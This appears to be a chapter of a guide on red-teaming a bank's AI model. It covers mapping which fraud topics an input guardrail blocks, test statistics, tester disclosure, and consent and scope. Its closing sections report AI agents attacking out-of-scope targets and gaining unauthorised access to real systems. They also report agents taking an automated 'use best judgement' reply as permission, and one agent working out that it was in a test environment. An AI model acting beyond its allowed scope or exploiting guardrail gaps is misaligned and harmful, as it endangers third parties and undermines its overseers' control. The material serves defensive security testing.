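In one of Microsoft's published cases, the team started with reconnaissance, scanning the services behind a video-processing application that used generative AI. They found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A test of the model alone would have missed the weakness because it was in ordinary software.

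Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to choose the impacts first and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them. Their ontology has no separate category for what the actor knows, but NIST's taxonomy does, so the bank's threat model can combine the two.

### The bank's threat model before and after

The tester should label each entry in the model by the evidence for it. An *observed* entry records what happened in the tester's own exchanges with the system. An *inferred* entry is a conclusion from those exchanges, though another explanation might also fit them. An *assumed* entry has no evidence from this system. The tester also gives each entry a confidence rating. High means that the tester expects such entries to be wrong less than one time in ten, medium means up to one in three, and low means more often than that.

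Suppose the tester sends 40 probes from a customer's account to find the guardrail's block signature. They then send 20 questions on each of three subjects that interest fraudsters: held transfers, card freezes and account recovery (the process for customers who have lost their logins). The guardrail blocks 17 of the questions about held transfers and 16 about card freezes. None of the replies about account recovery has the block signature, but 14 are still refusals, and the other six give harmless general advice.

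| Part | Before reconnaissance | After reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|
| System: input guardrail | Blocks fraud questions on all subjects (assumed, medium) | Blocks most questions about held transfers and card freezes (inferred, high) but few or none about account recovery (inferred, medium) |
| System: model | Declines what the guardrail misses (assumed, low) | 14 of 20 questions about account recovery drew a refusal without the block signature (observed, high) |
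| System: output guardrail | Exists (assumed, low) | Exists (assumed, low) |
| System: monitoring | An analyst reviews repeated fraud questions (assumed, medium) | An analyst reviews repeated fraud questions (assumed, medium) |
| Actor | A fraudster with one customer account (assumed, high) | A fraudster with one customer account (assumed, high) |
| Actor's knowledge | Whatever the bank has published (assumed, high) | Also the block signature and the subjects it appears on (inferred, high) |
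| Tactics and techniques | Asks about every fraud subject (assumed, low) | Probes briefly, then concentrates on account recovery (inferred, medium) |
| Weakness | The guardrail misses some fraud questions (assumed, medium) | Only the model protects the rules on account recovery (inferred, medium) |
| Impact | The fraudster learns which amounts trigger checks (assumed, medium) | The fraudster learns how the bank identifies customers who have lost their logins (assumed, medium) |

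The entry about account recovery has only medium confidence because the tester asked just 20 questions. If the guardrail blocked 14 per cent of such questions, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no blocks. The guardrail's block message might also be different for this subject, in which case the tester would have counted blocks as model refusals.

The impact is still an assumption after the profiling, because none of the six answers revealed anything secret. But the profiling did change which impact seems most likely. Beforehand, the bank was mainly worried about the amounts that trigger its checks. A fraudster who learned what the tester learned would probably try account recovery first.

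The entries on monitoring and the output guardrail haven't changed, because the probes produced no good evidence about either. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming should challenge the assumptions behind a design as well as look for faults in the finished product. The entries still marked "assumed" are assumptions to challenge, and the bank will have to help with most of them.

### From entries to tests

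The tester can now choose tests for particular layers and decide in advance what would show that the profile is wrong.

| Test | Layer | Result that would count against the profile | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send 20 new questions about held transfers | Input guardrail | 11 or fewer blocks | The supplier updates the guardrail |
| Send 20 new questions about account recovery | Model and system instructions | 5 or more guardrail blocks | The bank changes the model or its instructions |
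| Plant an invented fraud limit in a test copy and have the model repeat it | Output guardrail | The limit appears in the reply | The bank changes the output check |
| Have the bank's engineers request one test customer's transactions while logged in as another | Tool permissions | The payments system returns them | The bank adds a tool or changes a permission |
| Compare the bank's alerts with the tester's timetable | Monitoring | No alert for the 60 fraud questions | The bank changes its alert rules |

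The limits in the top two rows come from Fisher's exact test. If the guardrail blocked 17 of 20 questions in the profile and blocks 11 of 20 new ones, the one-sided p-value is about 0.04. Twelve blocks would give about 0.08, which is too weak to reject the profile. For account recovery, a rise from no blocks to five gives about 0.02. The tester should write these limits down before sending the questions, because it is easy to explain away a poor result afterwards.

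The output guardrail test uses a copy of the assistant that is instructed to include the invented limit. Without that instruction, the model might decline to give the limit, and the guardrail would have nothing to block.

A profile can also justify leaving tests out. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a small model that can't interpret certain complex inputs, so testing it for attacks that depend on them would waste resources. But a profile can be wrong, so it would be sensible to reserve perhaps a tenth of the testing for areas that look safe based on the profile.

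### When profiling is worth its cost

Every message used for profiling leaves one fewer for testing. Suppose the tester can send 400 messages and the bank is worried about ten fraud subjects. The guardrail blocks 80 per cent of suspect questions on nine of the subjects and none on the tenth. In the main test, each message has a 2 per cent chance of exposing a failure if it concerns the tenth subject and a 0.1 per cent chance otherwise.

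A tester without a profile might send 40 messages on each subject. The expected number of failures is

40 × 0.02 + 360 × 0.001 = 1.16.

Another tester first sends ten probes on each subject, which takes 100 messages. A covered subject has only about a one in ten million chance of producing no blocks in ten probes, so the tester can be confident about which subject is uncovered. Spending the other 300 messages there gives

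300 × 0.02 = 6

expected failures. All six might have the same cause, so the chance of finding at least one failure is a fairer comparison. It rises from 69 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

Now suppose the guardrail covers all ten subjects equally well, and every message has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a failure. Without a profile, 400 messages give two expected failures and an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. Profiling uses 100 of those messages, and the remaining 300 give 1.5 expected failures and a 78 per cent chance. The probes show that no subject deserves more attention than the others, which is useful to know but doesn't improve the test.

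In general, let N be the total number of messages and c the number spent on profiling. Let u be the failures per message without a profile and h the failures per message with one. Profiling increases the expected number of failures if (N − c) × h is greater than N × u, which is the same as

c / N < 1 − u / h.

In the first example, u is 0.0029 and h is 0.02, so profiling could take up to about 85 per cent of the messages and still be worthwhile. In the second, u and h are equal, so no amount of profiling is worthwhile.

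The tester can't know u and h in advance, so it makes sense to start small. If a subject is covered, three probes would all go unblocked only 0.8 per cent of the time. The tester could therefore begin with 30 probes and send more only on the subjects where nothing was blocked. Better still, the tester could ask the bank which subjects the guardrail covers. If the bank answers, that part of the profile requires no messages.

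### When to repeat the work

The bank knows when it changes its own instructions, but a supplier may update the guardrail without telling anyone. Each week, the bank could resend the tester's original 20 questions about held transfers. A classifier normally gives the same verdict on the same text, so even two or three changed verdicts would justify repeating the profile.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of testing and fixing, partly because a fix can introduce new risks. For example, if the bank extends its guardrail to cover account recovery, the guardrail may start blocking customers who really have lost their logins.

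The threat model can also go out of date when attackers improve, even if the system stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and hardened it against attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

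AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards disabled and with no security staff defending the network, so it doesn't show that a real company would have fared as badly. Even so, Engadget reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat as outdated any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. The bank should date its description of the fraudster as well as its description of the guardrail.

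### Realism or disclosure

So far the tester has known only what a customer could find out. Keeping it that way shows what an outsider can do and lets the bank learn whether its analysts notice. It also prevents managers from dismissing a weakness on the grounds that the tester had inside information. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that real attackers tend to use simple methods, and that most commercial systems don't give them the full access that more elaborate methods require. A weakness that only an insider could find may therefore be less urgent.

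The main argument for telling testers how the system works is that they have less time than attackers. A tester hired for two weeks has about 80 hours, while a fraudster who spends five hours a week on the assistant has 260 hours in a year and may share findings with others. Disclosure makes up for some of the difference. AI may also lower the cost of an attacker's time. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

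Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's red team took minutes to find a general way past the safety rules of earlier models, but several hours with later ones. If the bank's tester faces similar safeguards, working out the name of the guardrail will leave less time for the harder job of getting past it.

Government testers commonly receive inside information. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, access at various stages of a model's development.

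OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of what briefed testers can achieve. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and began learning its architecture before testing the released version. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack on the AI itself in a demonstration that worked about half the time. The case shows why testers need to understand how a system's layers fit together, although it can't establish how much the early access contributed.

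Disclosure also lets a tester examine one layer of defence with another switched off. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it without the cyber classifiers that normally block attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These figures describe the models' behaviour without the classifiers, so they don't predict how often such an attack would succeed against OpenAI's normal service, where the classifiers are on.

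In AISI's view, the main limitation of that test is that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Such signs can be hard to remove. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in one of its isolated test environments that worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. A bank that tests a copy of its assistant with obviously invented customers could have a similar problem.

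Briefing outsiders also carries risks. A report by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, relates these risks to levels of access. Google supported the report. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote it, told Compare the Cloud that the risks include leaks of intellectual property, compromise of the model and exploitation by state-sponsored attackers (*RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*). A tester who holds the bank's guardrail settings is a tempting target for fraudsters, so the bank should also ask how the tester will store the settings.

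Access also depends on the developer's goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But that month Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of AISI's pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI can still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

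The bank could combine the two approaches by giving the tester only a customer's account for two days, then the guardrail's settings and log for the remaining eight. The uninformed stage has to come first, because the tester can't forget the settings. Once the bank shares its records, the bank and the tester can check the threat model line by line. If a third of the "high" entries turn out to be wrong, the tester was overconfident, and the bank should trust the remaining entries less.

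AISI plans something similar for Zero Energy. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will have one starting position outside the network and another inside, to separate a model's ability to get in from what it can do once inside.

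### Consent and scope

The bank can consent to a test of its own assistant, but another company runs the model and a third supplies the guardrail. Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often handle training, deployment and application work in generative AI. The bank's permission doesn't necessarily bind its suppliers, whose terms may forbid this kind of testing or require notice. The bank should check both contracts and get any permission in writing before the first probe.

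The model provider probably sees all of the assistant's traffic as coming from one customer, the bank. If its monitoring wrongly flags the probes as abuse, the provider could suspend the bank's account, and the assistant would stop working for everyone. Testing from a separate account would limit the damage, but the bank would have to make sure it had the same guardrails and settings.

If the guardrail supplier retrains its product on customers' messages, as Sangfor does, the tester's probes could change the guardrail for other customers too. The bank can ask the supplier to exclude the test account's messages from training.

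The written scope should name the accounts the tester may use, the subjects, the hours and the maximum number of messages. It should also cover actions, because the assistant can freeze cards and open complaints. The tester should use only test customers' accounts, which should hold no real money. If a reply contains a real customer's details, the tester should stop, tell the bank and keep no copy beyond what the bank needs to investigate.

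The bank also has to decide whom to tell. If the analysts know about the test, the bank can't learn whether they would have noticed it. If nobody knows, an analyst may report the tester to the police. One solution is to tell a senior manager who isn't involved in the monitoring but can confirm that the test is genuine and stop it at any hour.

Written limits aren't enough, particularly when the tester uses AI agents. In July 2026, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs the same month. In that case, AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

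Stricter instructions reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. When AISI told GPT-6 Astra that only listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It also often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. If the bank's tester uses agents, a person should answer their requests for permission.

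Making actions outside the scope technically impossible is more reliable. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block such actions during a test. For the bank, the tester's software could be set to connect only to the assistant's address, use only the test accounts, and stop automatically at the agreed number of messages. The payments system could reject any request from those accounts that concerns a real customer. The bank should try out each limit before the test begins, since a misconfigured one may look fine until an agent gets past it.
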